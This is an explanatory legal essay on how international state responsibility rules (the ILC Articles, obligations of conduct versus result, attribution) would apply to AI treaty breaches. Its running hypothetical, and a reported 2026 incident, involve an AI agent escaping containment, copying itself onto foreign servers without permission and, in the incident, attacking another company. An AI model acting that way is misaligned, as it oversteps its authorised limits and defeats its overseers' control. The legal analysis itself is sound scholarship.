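# Obligations of Conduct and Obligations of Result in State Responsibility for AI Behaviour

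## What makes a state responsible for breaking an international rule on AI?

State responsibility is the area of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation and what it then owes other states. It developed around ships, embassies, borders and the treatment of foreigners, and its general rules contain nothing specific to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and campaigners are now discussing international prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. If states adopt any, the general rules will apply to breaches unless the states write special ones.

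Suppose a company in State A has a government licence to run an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. The agent copies itself, without anyone's permission, onto servers in State B. Both states are parties to a treaty under which they "shall ensure" that no AI system does this. On one reading, State A broke the treaty the moment the copy appeared in State B, however strict its licensing was. On the other, State A promised only to take reasonable care to prevent such copying, so it may not be in breach if it took that care.

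Although the treaty is imaginary, the facts are plausible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### The two elements of a wrongful act

Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), known as the ILC Articles. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and its Articles are not a treaty. The commentary it published with them, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), describes the work as partly codification (writing down existing law) and partly "progressive development".

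Article 1 sets out the basic principle that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails that state's responsibility. Under Article 2, an act or omission is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations. In the 1980 case over the American diplomats held in Tehran, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered first how far the acts were legally attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

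Attribution is the legal step that treats an act or omission as the state's own. A state cannot act by itself, so the International Law Commission requires "some action or omission by a human being or group" behind every act of a state. Because the AI agent in the example is neither a human being nor a group, its copying can engage State A's responsibility only through people. These might be the officials who licensed the agent and failed to stop it, or the company's staff, although the law treats the conduct of a private company's staff as the state's only in special circumstances.

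The second route to responsibility is through an omission. According to the International Law Commission, claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as claims based on positive acts, and there is no difference in principle between the two. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states, regardless of who had laid them.

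In the example, attribution need not be the main obstacle for State B. If State A's government failed to do something that the treaty required, that failure is State A's own conduct. It is harder to determine what the treaty required. Under Article 12 of the International Law Commission's text, a breach exists when a state's act "is not in conformity with what is required of it by that obligation". This definition looks circular, but in practice it means that the answer depends on the particular treaty, and so on which of the two readings of "shall ensure" applies.

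State A could not use its own legislation as a defence. Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful, so it would not matter that the company held a valid licence or that State A's officials followed domestic procedure. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, applied this principle in its first judgment, in 1923. Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal and argued that passage would have violated its neutrality orders. The Court held that a national order could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. By the same principle, if the company broke the terms of its licence, it committed an offence under State A's law, but that alone would not put State A in breach of the treaty.

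### Primary and secondary rules

International lawyers call the obligations themselves primary rules. A ban on self-copying AI would be one. Secondary rules apply whichever obligation is at issue. They cover how to attribute conduct, when a breach begins and ends, what excuses it, what the responsible state must do afterwards and which states may complain. Roberto Ago, who gave the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility its basic structure, insisted on keeping the two kinds of rule apart, and the Commission confined its Articles to the secondary rules. Other parts of the law determine the content of each obligation and the interpretation of each treaty.

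The negotiators of an AI treaty would not have to invent rules on the consequences of a breach, because the International Law Commission's Articles already contain them. If State A were in breach and the copies were still running, Article 30 would require it to end the breach, and Article 31 would require it to make full reparation for any injury. Under Article 55, the parties could also agree on special rules, for instance to limit the consequences of a breach. But the Articles do not determine how much State A had promised, so the negotiators would have to define that in the treaty.

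A state sometimes owes compensation for damage caused by conduct that no rule forbids, and the Articles do not cover that duty either. The International Law Commission treats it as a separate primary obligation, so the state acts wrongfully only if it fails to pay. State A and State B could therefore agree that State A will compensate victims of runaway agents without anyone having to show that State A broke the ban.

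### Damage and fault

International law has no further general requirement that somebody suffered harm or was to blame, though readers used to domestic law may expect both. Whether either is required depends on the primary rule.

The International Law Commission's example of a breach without damage is a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact the law is in breach, and no other party has to show any loss. The same would hold for the servers in State B if the treaty prohibited the copying as such, even though the copies sat idle and caused no loss. If the treaty prohibited only copying that causes serious harm, State B would have to prove the harm. Damage also matters to reparation, which covers the injury that the breach caused. After a harmless breach, State B could insist that the copying stop, and perhaps that State A give assurances against repetition,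 but it would have little to claim in compensation.

Similarly, a state can commit a wrongful act without intending any harm, so State A could not excuse itself by showing that nobody in its government wanted the agent to spread. Some primary rules do include a mental element. The Genocide Convention's definition of genocide, for example, requires an "intent to destroy" a protected group. Other rules are broken through negligence or a lack of due diligence, meaning the care a state could reasonably have taken given the risk.

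The International Law Commission declined to set a presumption between these standards, and this is probably the most important point for AI in its commentary on Article 2. Without a default rule, general law does not fill the gap when negotiators leave the standard of care out of an AI treaty, and the meaning of a vague clause is harder to predict. State B would argue that "shall ensure" should be read literally. State A would reply that no government can promise how every piece of software in its territory will behave, and that the parties cannot have intended such a promise. Each would have to argue from the treaty's wording, object and purpose, and a tribunal could reasonably side with either.

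Loose wording can also make too many states responsible. Taken literally, a duty on all parties to ensure that no AI system copies itself binds State B, whose servers now hold the copy, as much as State A. A third party with no AI industry would also be in breach. Drafters can avoid this absurd result by limiting the duty to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, meaning activities over which it has legal authority or factual power.

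### What an AI red line is

An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree, or are urged to agree, must never happen. The term became prominent in diplomacy through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign that the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced at a high-level UN meeting on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley organised the campaign. Their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations among the signatories. The signatories now include over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations.

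The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It offers examples without endorsing a particular list, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Under its suggested timetable, governments would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define a fuller set at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them, so a binding treaty would still have been some way off even if everything had gone to plan. Transformer's news report on the launch, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, predicted that it would be hard to turn the words into action.

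With less than a month of 2026 left, states have not concluded the agreement, but they have issued political statements on closely related matters. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal, national leaders and ministers and the President of the European Commission write that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The signatories want mandatory testing before release and want UN members to explore a new institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They list no prohibited uses or behaviours and take on no legal duty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries behind the appeal on 22 September and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them, although the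 list remained open.

Three of those absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, joined six other countries and nine companies in a further declaration on 9 November. It covers evaluation, safety standards and incident reporting, and again has no list of prohibitions. One passage in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) touches on the problem of State A and State B. The policy makers among the signatories recognise a need for legal frameworks to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". But they give legal certainty for AI companies as a reason, and do not say what a state itself would be responsible for.

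Progress on individual red lines has been no faster. The campaign's examples include lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN-backed talks on them in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. His request in effect moves the target to late 2027, and a framework to manage risks need not include any prohibitions.

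### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

The campaign distinguishes two kinds of red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, explains the distinction most fully. A red line on uses restricts the people and organisations that deploy or operate a system. For example, nobody may use a system for mass surveillance, even if it is capable of it. A red line on behaviours requires that the system be designed never to do the prohibited thing, even when a user tells it to. For example, an agent helping a user with home security would not track the neighbours' movements. Unauthorised self-copying is a prohibited behaviour of this second kind, and the essay treats it as one of the easier ones to define because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since a system that looks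 for more computing capacity may simply be doing its job.

A ban on uses of AI addresses people. If they are the state's own officials, as with a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, the treaty can forbid the state to do it. If they are private users, the state can prohibit the use and investigate and punish violations in familiar ways. A ban on AI behaviours instead addresses an AI system, which has no duties in international law and cannot join or breach a treaty. International law does recognise some legal persons other than states, and the ICJ has held that the United Nations can bear international rights and duties, but no comparable rule exists for software.

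Even advocates of rules on AI behaviour end up addressing the people behind the system. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists self-replication under behaviours, but its wording would prohibit "the development and deployment" of systems capable of replicating without explicit human authorisation, which are things companies do. This wording also changes when the violation occurs. Under a ban on developing capable systems, the company in State A would have broken the rule when it built the agent, perhaps months before any copy reached State B. Under the treaty in the example, there is no violation until the agent copies itself.

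Both versions leave open what State A owes. The OECD essay places the burden of proving safety on developers, which is a sensible way to regulate companies, but a treaty binds the states that join it, so its drafters would still have to decide what the state must do. State A might have to guarantee that no agent under its jurisdiction ever copies itself without permission. It might instead have to make reasonable efforts to stop companies from losing control of their agents, or only take certain fixed steps, such as testing every agent before licensing it. "Shall ensure" could plausibly mean either the guarantee or the reasonable efforts, and whether State A is in breach depends on which it means.

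## How do obligations of conduct, result and prevention differ?

If "shall ensure" is a guarantee, it creates an obligation of result, which a state breaches whenever the required outcome does not occur, however hard it tried. If the phrase requires only reasonable care, it creates an obligation of conduct, which a state breaches only when it makes less than the required effort. Courts usually judge that effort by the standard of due diligence.

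An obligation of prevention is a duty to stop others from causing a given event. It is harder to classify because the treaty names an outcome but usually requires only effort, since governments can rarely control other people completely. International lawyers still disagree about whether a careless state breaches such a duty before the event happens.

### The French origin of the distinction

The distinction comes from French contract law. The scholar René Demogue proposed it early in the twentieth century, according to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the European Review of Private Law. Under an *obligation de résultat*, a party guarantees a specific result. Under an *obligation de moyens*, or obligation of means, the party owes only care in carrying out the contract.

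A carrier and a doctor are the usual illustrations. If a carrier agrees to deliver a crate and it never arrives, the carrier has normally broken the contract, even if the driver was careful. A doctor does not promise a cure, so a patient who fails to recover has a claim only if the treatment was careless. One reason for the difference is that a competent carrier can nearly always deliver, but good treatment still fails some patients.

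Lawyers outside France use the distinction less. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999), the German member Bruno Simma said that it had almost no place in German law. Emmanuel Addo of Ghana added that the concepts were unknown in the common law.

### How Ago changed the meaning

Roberto Ago brought the two terms into the law of state responsibility as the Commission's special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts on a topic. The Commission provisionally adopted his Articles 20 and 21 in 1977. Article 20 dealt with obligations to adopt a particular course of conduct, and Article 21 with obligations to achieve a specified result by whatever means the state chose. Ago therefore divided obligations by how freely the state could choose its means, whereas French lawyers divided them by whether a party had guaranteed the outcome.

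The change almost reversed the original meaning. If a treaty requires State A to pass a law that makes testing compulsory for AI agents, the obligation is one of conduct in Ago's terms, because the treaty specifies the act. A French lawyer would call it an obligation of result, because State A breaches it by not passing the law, however hard the government tried to get the bill through parliament. Ago classed the duty to protect a foreign embassy as one of result, because the host state chooses how to guard the building. In French terms it is a duty of means, because the host state normally owes only reasonable care.

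Simma observed that the reversal had gone unnoticed for many years and suggested that the Commission should perhaps take comparative law more seriously. Because of the reversal, Commission documents from the 1970s to the 1990s can still mislead readers. The ICJ now uses "obligation of conduct" to mean a duty of care, which is roughly the French sense.

### The 1978 debate on prevention

Ago next proposed a separate Article 23 for obligations to prevent a given event. Under his draft, a state would breach such an obligation only if the event occurred "following a lack of prevention on the part of the State". In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1476th meeting* (1978), he explained that the state had to be negligent and the event had to happen because of that negligence. A host state was therefore not in breach if a crowd stormed an embassy despite adequate guards, or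 if it posted no guards but nobody attacked.

Ago drew on governments' answers to a questionnaire for the 1930 codification conference in The Hague. Austria had replied that a failure to protect even diplomats and foreign heads of state did not engage responsibility until somebody committed an injurious act. Ago also pointed out that states did not bring claims or diplomatic complaints until something had happened. This second argument is fairly weak, because a state has little reason to litigate over a lapse that did it no harm, even if it thinks the lapse was unlawful.

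Paul Reuter, a French member of the International Law Commission, asked whether a host state would be free of responsibility if an ambassador escaped an assassination attempt by his own efforts, since there was no damage. Ago replied the next day that the event to prevent was the attack, so the host state would be responsible even though the ambassador was unhurt (*Summary record of the 1477th meeting*, 1978).

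That reply does not address Reuter's other example, in which a state has neglected its precautions against pollution but no disaster has yet occurred. Reuter proposed distinguishing the cases by how well the state could foresee the risk. If nobody could calculate the risk beforehand, only the damage would reveal it, and the state would have had no apparent duty to act earlier. If the state could define the risk precisely, it should take proportionate measures, and failing to take them would itself be a breach. On Reuter's approach, State A would be in breach as soon as it ignored test results showing that the agent could copy itself.

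Frank Njenga of Kenya took a similar view of embassies. If a host state knew that an attack was coming and did nothing, it had already failed to provide protection. But his redraft still required both a failure to prevent the event and the event itself.

Members also disagreed about where Article 23 belonged. Nikolai Ushakov of the Soviet Union wondered whether Ago had created a third kind of obligation. Ago answered that prevention was a special obligation of result, since the state chose its means and the required result was that the event did not happen. Sompong Sucharitkul of Thailand thought prevention was not exclusively an obligation of conduct or of result, but was closer to result. Quentin-Baxter of New Zealand thought Article 21 already covered the point.

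The Peruvian member, Calle y Calle, wanted Article 23 to require only reasonable measures. He recalled that Latin American countries had once faced a "claims industry", in which foreigners demanded compensation for virtually unavoidable damage. Ago agreed that duties of prevention normally went no further than what was reasonable and possible, but he refused to put this in the article. He argued that the required degree of care depended on each primary rule, and that some rules might be absolute. The Commission adopted a reworded Article 23 that year.

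### Why the Commission dropped the classification

Scholars soon criticised Ago's scheme. The French international lawyer Jean Combacau argued in 1981 that the borrowed distinction was neither clear nor very significant in international law, which needed its own theory of obligations. As the Indian member Sreenivasa Rao reminded the Commission in 1999, Combacau had also explained that a duty of conduct is for cases where the outcome is unpredictable but the state can still strive for it by specified means. Ago's test depended on whether the state was free to choose its means, so it did not account for uncertainty about the outcome, which is the reason a doctor owes only care.

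Pierre-Marie Dupuy (1999), in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, judged the classification useless because it was both "too rigid and too approximate". For example, a treaty might require State A to test every agent but let its regulator choose the tests. That duty would fall partly under Article 20 and partly under Article 21. Dupuy suggested the plainer names "obligation to endeavour" and "obligation to achieve", which he thought might help to identify when a breach begins.

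James Crawford, an Australian lawyer who was by then special rapporteur, recommended deleting Articles 20, 21 and 23. He argued that the distinction belonged to the interpretation of primary rules, whereas the Commission was writing secondary rules. Calling an obligation one of conduct or result did not change the consequences of breaching it. Peter Tomka of Slovakia, who wanted to keep the articles, conceded that the consequences were unlikely to differ.

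Crawford had also searched for judicial decisions that used Ago's distinction and found very little. In the *ELSI* case, a dispute between the United States and Italy that the ICJ decided in 1989, Judge Schwebel relied on the distinction in a dissent, but it had no effect on the majority's decision. Several governments had criticised the articles as overrefined and impractical.

The second paragraph of Article 21, which covered situations in which a state first fell short of the required result and later corrected the shortfall, was more troubling. Constantine Economides of Greece gave the harmless example of a state that has promised its neighbour a quantity of water from one river, reduces the supply, and then makes up the difference from another river. But the Commission's old commentary also implied that a state could cure a human rights violation by paying compensation afterwards. Crawford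 called this unacceptable, and even Rao, who wanted to keep the paragraph, agreed with him about torture and arbitrary detention.

Rao thought the distinction was valuable for developing countries, which do not all have the means to achieve a given result. Crawford replied that the articles had never determined which obligations were of which type, or whether a state's means were relevant to its performance. He was right, because Articles 20 and 21 would give no extra protection to a poor country whose treaty required it to guarantee a result.

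Simma considered the distinction "cognitive rather than normative", meaning that it helped lawyers understand a rule but was not a rule itself. As a compromise, he suggested removing it from the articles and discussing it in the commentary, and the Commission did so in the final text of 2001.

### What remains in Articles 12 and 14

Under Article 12, a state's act can be a breach whatever the obligation's "origin or character". The word "character" covers the distinction between conduct and result, so a state cannot escape responsibility by showing that its duty was only one of conduct. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that the distinction may help determine when a breach has occurred. It adds that conduct and result are not the only possible categories, and that the distinction has no specific consequences under the Articles.

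The Commission's example is *Colozza v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1985. An Italian court had tried a man in his absence and sentenced him to six years in prison, although he had no actual notice of the trial. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result. But besides comparing the hearing he should have had with the one he got, it examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective, an inquiry one would expect under an obligation of conduct.

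Ago's Article 23 partly survives in Article 14(3), which concerns the timing of a breach. When a state has an obligation to prevent a given event, the breach "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event continues in violation of the obligation. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, the breach continued as long as the pollution did.

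Not every breach of this kind continues. The Commission notes that if a state has promised to prevent the publication of certain information, publication may defeat the whole point of the promise, leaving nothing to prevent. A duty to stop the theft and release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, would probably work the same way. If the treaty also covers copies that keep running, self-copying is more like the smelter, where the breach continued.

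### Does a state breach a duty to prevent before the event?

Article 14(3) gives the clearest textual support for the view that a state breaches a duty to prevent only when the event occurs. The ICJ applied the same rule to the duty to prevent genocide in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007). Supporters can also cite *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube. Czechoslovakia spent about a year building works on its own territory to divert the river, and the ICJ held that the breach occurred only when it actually diverted the river. This precedent is less useful than Article 14(3) because the diversion was Czechoslovakia's own act, not an event it had failed to prevent.

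The opposing view starts from the Commission's commentary on the same paragraph, which explains that obligations of prevention usually require only best efforts. States must take all reasonable or necessary measures, but they do not guarantee that the event will not occur. If a state owes only effort, it seems to breach the obligation as soon as it fails to make that effort. Article 12 supports this view, since a breach exists whenever a state's conduct does not match what the obligation requires. Rao drew this conclusion in 1999. He wanted to treat prevention as a duty of conduct, and thought such duties had the advantage of making states accountable before any harm occurred.

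Waiting for the event before finding a breach can seem arbitrary. Two governments might be equally negligent in overseeing their AI companies, yet only the one where the event happens to occur would be in breach. But the event gives the parties a definite date and something concrete to investigate. Without it, they could argue indefinitely about whether a government is careful enough.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because treaties can impose either duty. Ago himself accepted in 1978 that some obligations directly require specific conduct, even if their indirect purpose is to prevent something else. His example was the duty not to tolerate terrorist organisations that target another state. A government breaches it by letting such an organisation operate, even if no attack follows. Under the Commission's commentary, the moment of breach likewise depends on the particular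 primary rule. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, requires the host state to "take all appropriate steps" to protect an embassy, which is more naturally a duty to act than a duty to prevent an event.

A bare promise to "prevent" something is harder to classify. State A would have the better argument there, because a tribunal would probably begin with Article 14(3). Suppose State B learns that State A licenses agents without any testing. If a breach requires the event, State B can protest but cannot show a violation until an agent has copied itself. If the lack of care is enough, State B can demand that State A comply at once. AI red lines often concern irreversible harm, so negotiators who want a breach to arise before the harm occurs would do well to require the precautions expressly.

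### The ICJ's climate opinion

The International Court of Justice discussed the distinction in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Participating states and organisations had disagreed about whether certain duties in the climate treaties, particularly the Paris Agreement, were obligations of conduct or of result. In paragraph 175 the Court called the distinction "a useful one" and noted that it had applied it before, including in the *Bosnian Genocide* and *Pulp Mills* judgments. But it observed that the distinction was not necessarily "impermeable". An obligation may have features of both types, the two types often coexist, and some treaty provisions do not readily fit either category. Each provision therefore needs to be examined on its own terms and in light of the circumstances.

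The Court also rejected the idea that one type is inherently more onerous. The burden depends on what the state has to achieve or attempt, though people often assume that an obligation of result must be heavier. If State A had to publish a list of licensed AI agents every year, it would owe a result, but one official could probably produce the list. If it had to exercise due diligence over every AI company in its territory, it would owe only conduct, but it might need a large regulator with expert staff. According to the Court, obligations of conduct in environmental law require a state to act with due diligence and use "all the means at [its] disposal".

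An advisory opinion does not bind states, and the Court was discussing climate treaties. Even so, paragraph 175 makes it unlikely that State A could win merely by calling its obligation under the AI treaty one of conduct. State A would still have to show that its licensing and supervision met the standard.

### Human rights as duties of result

Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and later on the ICJ, opposed treating human rights duties as obligations of conduct. In *Baldeón-García v. Peru* (2006), the Inter-American Court's majority held that the duties to prevent, investigate and punish violations were duties of best efforts. Cançado Trindade agreed that states must act diligently, but insisted that they must also achieve the result. Otherwise a government could pass weak legislation, cite it as its effort, and leave the perpetrators unpunished.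 He also regarded access to justice as part of *jus cogens*, the rules from which states may never depart, and thought a duty of mere effort was incompatible with that status.

Cançado Trindade (2012) made the argument again at the ICJ in a case about Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, whom Senegal had neither tried nor extradited. In *Obligation de poursuivre ou d'extrader*, he headed one section "Obligations of Result, and Not of Simple Conduct". He also gave particular weight to a 2006 decision of the UN Committee against Torture, which had found Senegal in violation and held that the complexity of its judicial proceedings was no excuse.

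The usual reply is that no government can guarantee what private people will do. In a 1988 case about a demonstration in Austria, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must take reasonable and appropriate measures to protect lawful demonstrations but cannot guarantee that they will proceed peacefully. States cannot guarantee the outcome of investigations either, because witnesses die and evidence disappears, and a state that promised a conviction in every case would have to abandon fair trials. Even in Habré's case, the Committee against Torture accepted that Senegal need not prosecute if it could show there was not enough evidence.

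Cançado Trindade's fear of impunity also assumes that an obligation of conduct is easy to satisfy. Economides had warned the Commission in 1999 that many states wrongly believed such obligations never entailed responsibility. A government that passes a law it knows is ineffective has not exercised due diligence, so it is already in breach. Cançado Trindade's example of irreparable damage was a death caused by a state's lack of diligence, which an obligation of conduct would also cover. His argument is more persuasive where the state itself controls the result, as when its officials must not torture a prisoner. The same would be true of a ban on a state's own uses of AI.

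### Five forms of the duty

Negotiators can avoid much of this dispute by specifying what the state must do and when it will be in breach. The table lists five forms that State A's duty could take, where X is an AI agent copying itself without permission. "Ensure" is used literally here, to mean guarantee. A duty to complete a specified step is a procedural obligation, which Ago would have called an obligation of conduct. One treaty could contain several of these forms, so State A might comply with one clause and breach another.

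| Form of the duty | What counts as a breach | State A's position |
|---|---|---|
| The state must not do X | The state's own conduct amounts to X | In breach if the copying counts as State A's own act, for example because its armed forces ordered it. The company's licence alone would not normally be enough. |
| The state must ensure that nobody does X | X occurs within the scope of the duty, however careful the state was | In breach when the copy appears in State B, even if its licensing was excellent. |
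| The state must prevent X with due diligence, and is in breach only if X occurs | X occurs after the state failed to take reasonable measures against it | In breach when the copy appears, provided that State A neglected measures that could have prevented it. Careless licensing alone is not a breach. |
| The state must exercise diligence whether or not X occurs | The state's care falls below the required standard | In breach as soon as its licensing or supervision is inadequate, even if the agent never copies itself. If its care was adequate, the copying does not put it in breach. |
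| The state must complete a specified step, such as testing every agent before licensing it | The state omits the step or misses the deadline | In breach when it licenses the agent without the test, even if the agent never copies itself. If it carried out the test as required, it has complied with this duty despite the copying. |

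## When does an AI system's behaviour count as the state's own act?

If a treaty forbids State A itself to do something (the first of the five forms in the table), State A is in breach only if the copying is its own act. That depends mostly on whether the army, a state laboratory, a contractor or an independent company was running the AI agent.

Under Articles 4 to 11 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state answers mainly for its organs of government and for others who act under their direction, instigation or control. Beyond the listed cases, it answers for other people's conduct only if it has given a "specific undertaking or guarantee". The Commission explains that international law avoids treating everything a state's citizens and companies do as the state's conduct, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

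### Armed forces and state laboratories

Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs, whatever their function, rank or level of government. This includes the lowest-ranking soldier and a provincial ministry, and a federal state cannot plead that its constitution gives it no power over the province. The rule applies even if the conduct was commercial. If State A's army runs the agent, anything its officers do with the agent in their official capacity is State A's conduct.

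A state laboratory's status depends on how the government has set it up. A laboratory inside a ministry is a state organ, even if State A's domestic law denies it that status. A laboratory that is a separate company is not an organ merely because the government owns every share, since international law generally respects the separateness of companies. In *SEDCO*, a 1987 case before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute companies' conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result.

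### Contractors with public powers

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include private security firms that act as prison guards and airlines with delegated powers over immigration. Only their exercise of that authority counts as an act of the state. If a railway company has police powers, for example, its policing counts but its ticket sales do not.

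An AI contractor would therefore come under Article 5 if State A's law empowered it to decide visa applications. Its use of an AI system to decide them would then be State A's conduct, but its operation of a consumer chatbot would not. A licence alone would not bring the company in the original example under Article 5, because the law must confer public authority, not just permit an activity as part of general regulation.

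Articles 6, 9 and 10 will seldom matter for AI. They cover organs that one state lends to another, people who take over government functions when the authorities have collapsed, and successful rebels.

### Officials who disobey

Under Article 7, official conduct remains the state's own even if the official exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions. The classic case is *Caire*, which a French-Mexican claims commission decided in 1929. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that the state had given them.

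Article 7 does not cover purely private acts. If a researcher in State A's ministry laboratory releases the agent from its servers against orders, the release is probably State A's act, but the same researcher's experiments at home with a downloaded model are not. The article applies only to organs and to bodies with governmental authority, so Article 8 governs an ordinary contractor's disobedience.

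### The effective control test

Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state if the people involved acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the allegedly wrongful conduct.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ considered how much control a state must have over a group for the group's conduct to count as the state's own. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to attribute all their conduct to the United States. The Court refused, holding that neither heavy subsidies nor general control over a force that depended on American help was enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support for the contras.

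In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", under which a state had to finance and equip a group and also help plan and supervise its military operations. The Commission pointed out that *Tadić* concerned individual criminal responsibility, and the ICJ kept its stricter test in *Bosnian Genocide*.

Licensing, funding or buying from an AI company normally falls well short of effective control. A licence allows the company to run agents but does not direct what it does with them. A research grant or a defence contract may keep the company in business, but the International Court of Justice did not attribute the contras' acts to the United States even though they depended on American money. A government customer can specify a product in detail without directing how the company tests it. If State A's intelligence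 service hired the company to plant copies of an AI agent on State B's servers, however, the act would be attributable to State A because the company would be acting on its instructions.

The case is harder if the defence ministry tells a contractor to test the agent on a closed network and the agent escapes. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to people who are not its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A tribunal would ask whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if ministry officials had effective control of the test itself, the contractor's conduct would be attributable to State A even if the contractor ignored particular instructions.

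### Conduct the state adopts later

Under Article 11, a state can make private conduct its own after the fact, as Iran did in the Tehran hostages case when it decided to maintain the militants' occupation of the embassy. The state must clearly acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, so State A's ministers could praise the company's agent without making State A responsible for it. State A would be adopting the agent's conduct if the intelligence service took over the copies in State B and announced that they were now a government operation. Where adoption is unequivocal, the Commission sees good reason to treat the state as responsible from the time the conduct began.

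### When a government system acts against its instructions

Suppose an AI agent belongs to State A's army and has instructions to stay on military servers, but copies itself to a server in State B. If a soldier had disobeyed instructions in this way while acting in an official capacity, Article 7 would apply. But the article covers an organ, person or entity, and the Commission used these words to mean human beings and groups of human beings.

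The usual solution is to look to the officials who deployed the system. Bérénice Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), argues that the relevant human conduct often shifts from the operator to the people who chose the system. If a soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid and can also see the target, attribution rests on the soldier's own conduct. An air defence system in automatic mode leaves the operator too little time to intervene meaningfully, so attribution rests on the decision to activate it and set its limits. Systems that recommend targets fall in between, because the operator formally decides but may be unable to assess recommendations produced at great speed from vast amounts of data. Attribution can then rest on the operator's conduct or on the decision to adopt the system, depending on how much control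 the operator actually had.

Boutin also considers future systems so autonomous that their link to human conduct might be too weak for attribution. One could treat such a system as an agent of the state under Article 8, and perhaps apply Article 7 when it acts against instructions. She finds this problematic because it implies that AI systems are independent agents, and would prefer to preserve the human role. For military AI generally, she concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" in state responsibility.

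In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) similarly argues that if a fully autonomous weapon kills civilians because a commander deployed it without doing everything feasible to verify the target, the commander's decision is attributable to the state under Articles 4 and 7. But she thinks it may be unfair to make a commander face military justice over a complex weapon that had passed its legal review and then malfunctioned. She therefore proposes treating such weapons like state organs, while acknowledging that this is not yet the law.

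The choice between the two routes could decide State B's case. If Article 7 applied by analogy, the copying itself would be State A's act, and State A would have broken a ban on self-copying however carefully the army had tested the agent. If only the officials' conduct is attributable to State A, its act is the deployment, and State B must show that the deployment, or poor supervision afterwards, breached the treaty. State B could reply that deploying an agent includes what the agent later does, much as firing a shell includes where it lands. That argument is good if the tests had shown a risk of copying, but weaker if they had not.

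Others think that rules built on human conduct leave a gap. Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), argues that Article 7 covers only the commander who approved a system, and not the acts of a fully autonomous system. Gupta also criticises Boutin for relying on causation. This criticism has some merit, since the Commission bases attribution on legal criteria and not merely on factual causes. But Gupta is wrong to say that Boutin absolves the state when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. Boutin describes a way to attribute the system's conduct to the state, although she dislikes that approach.

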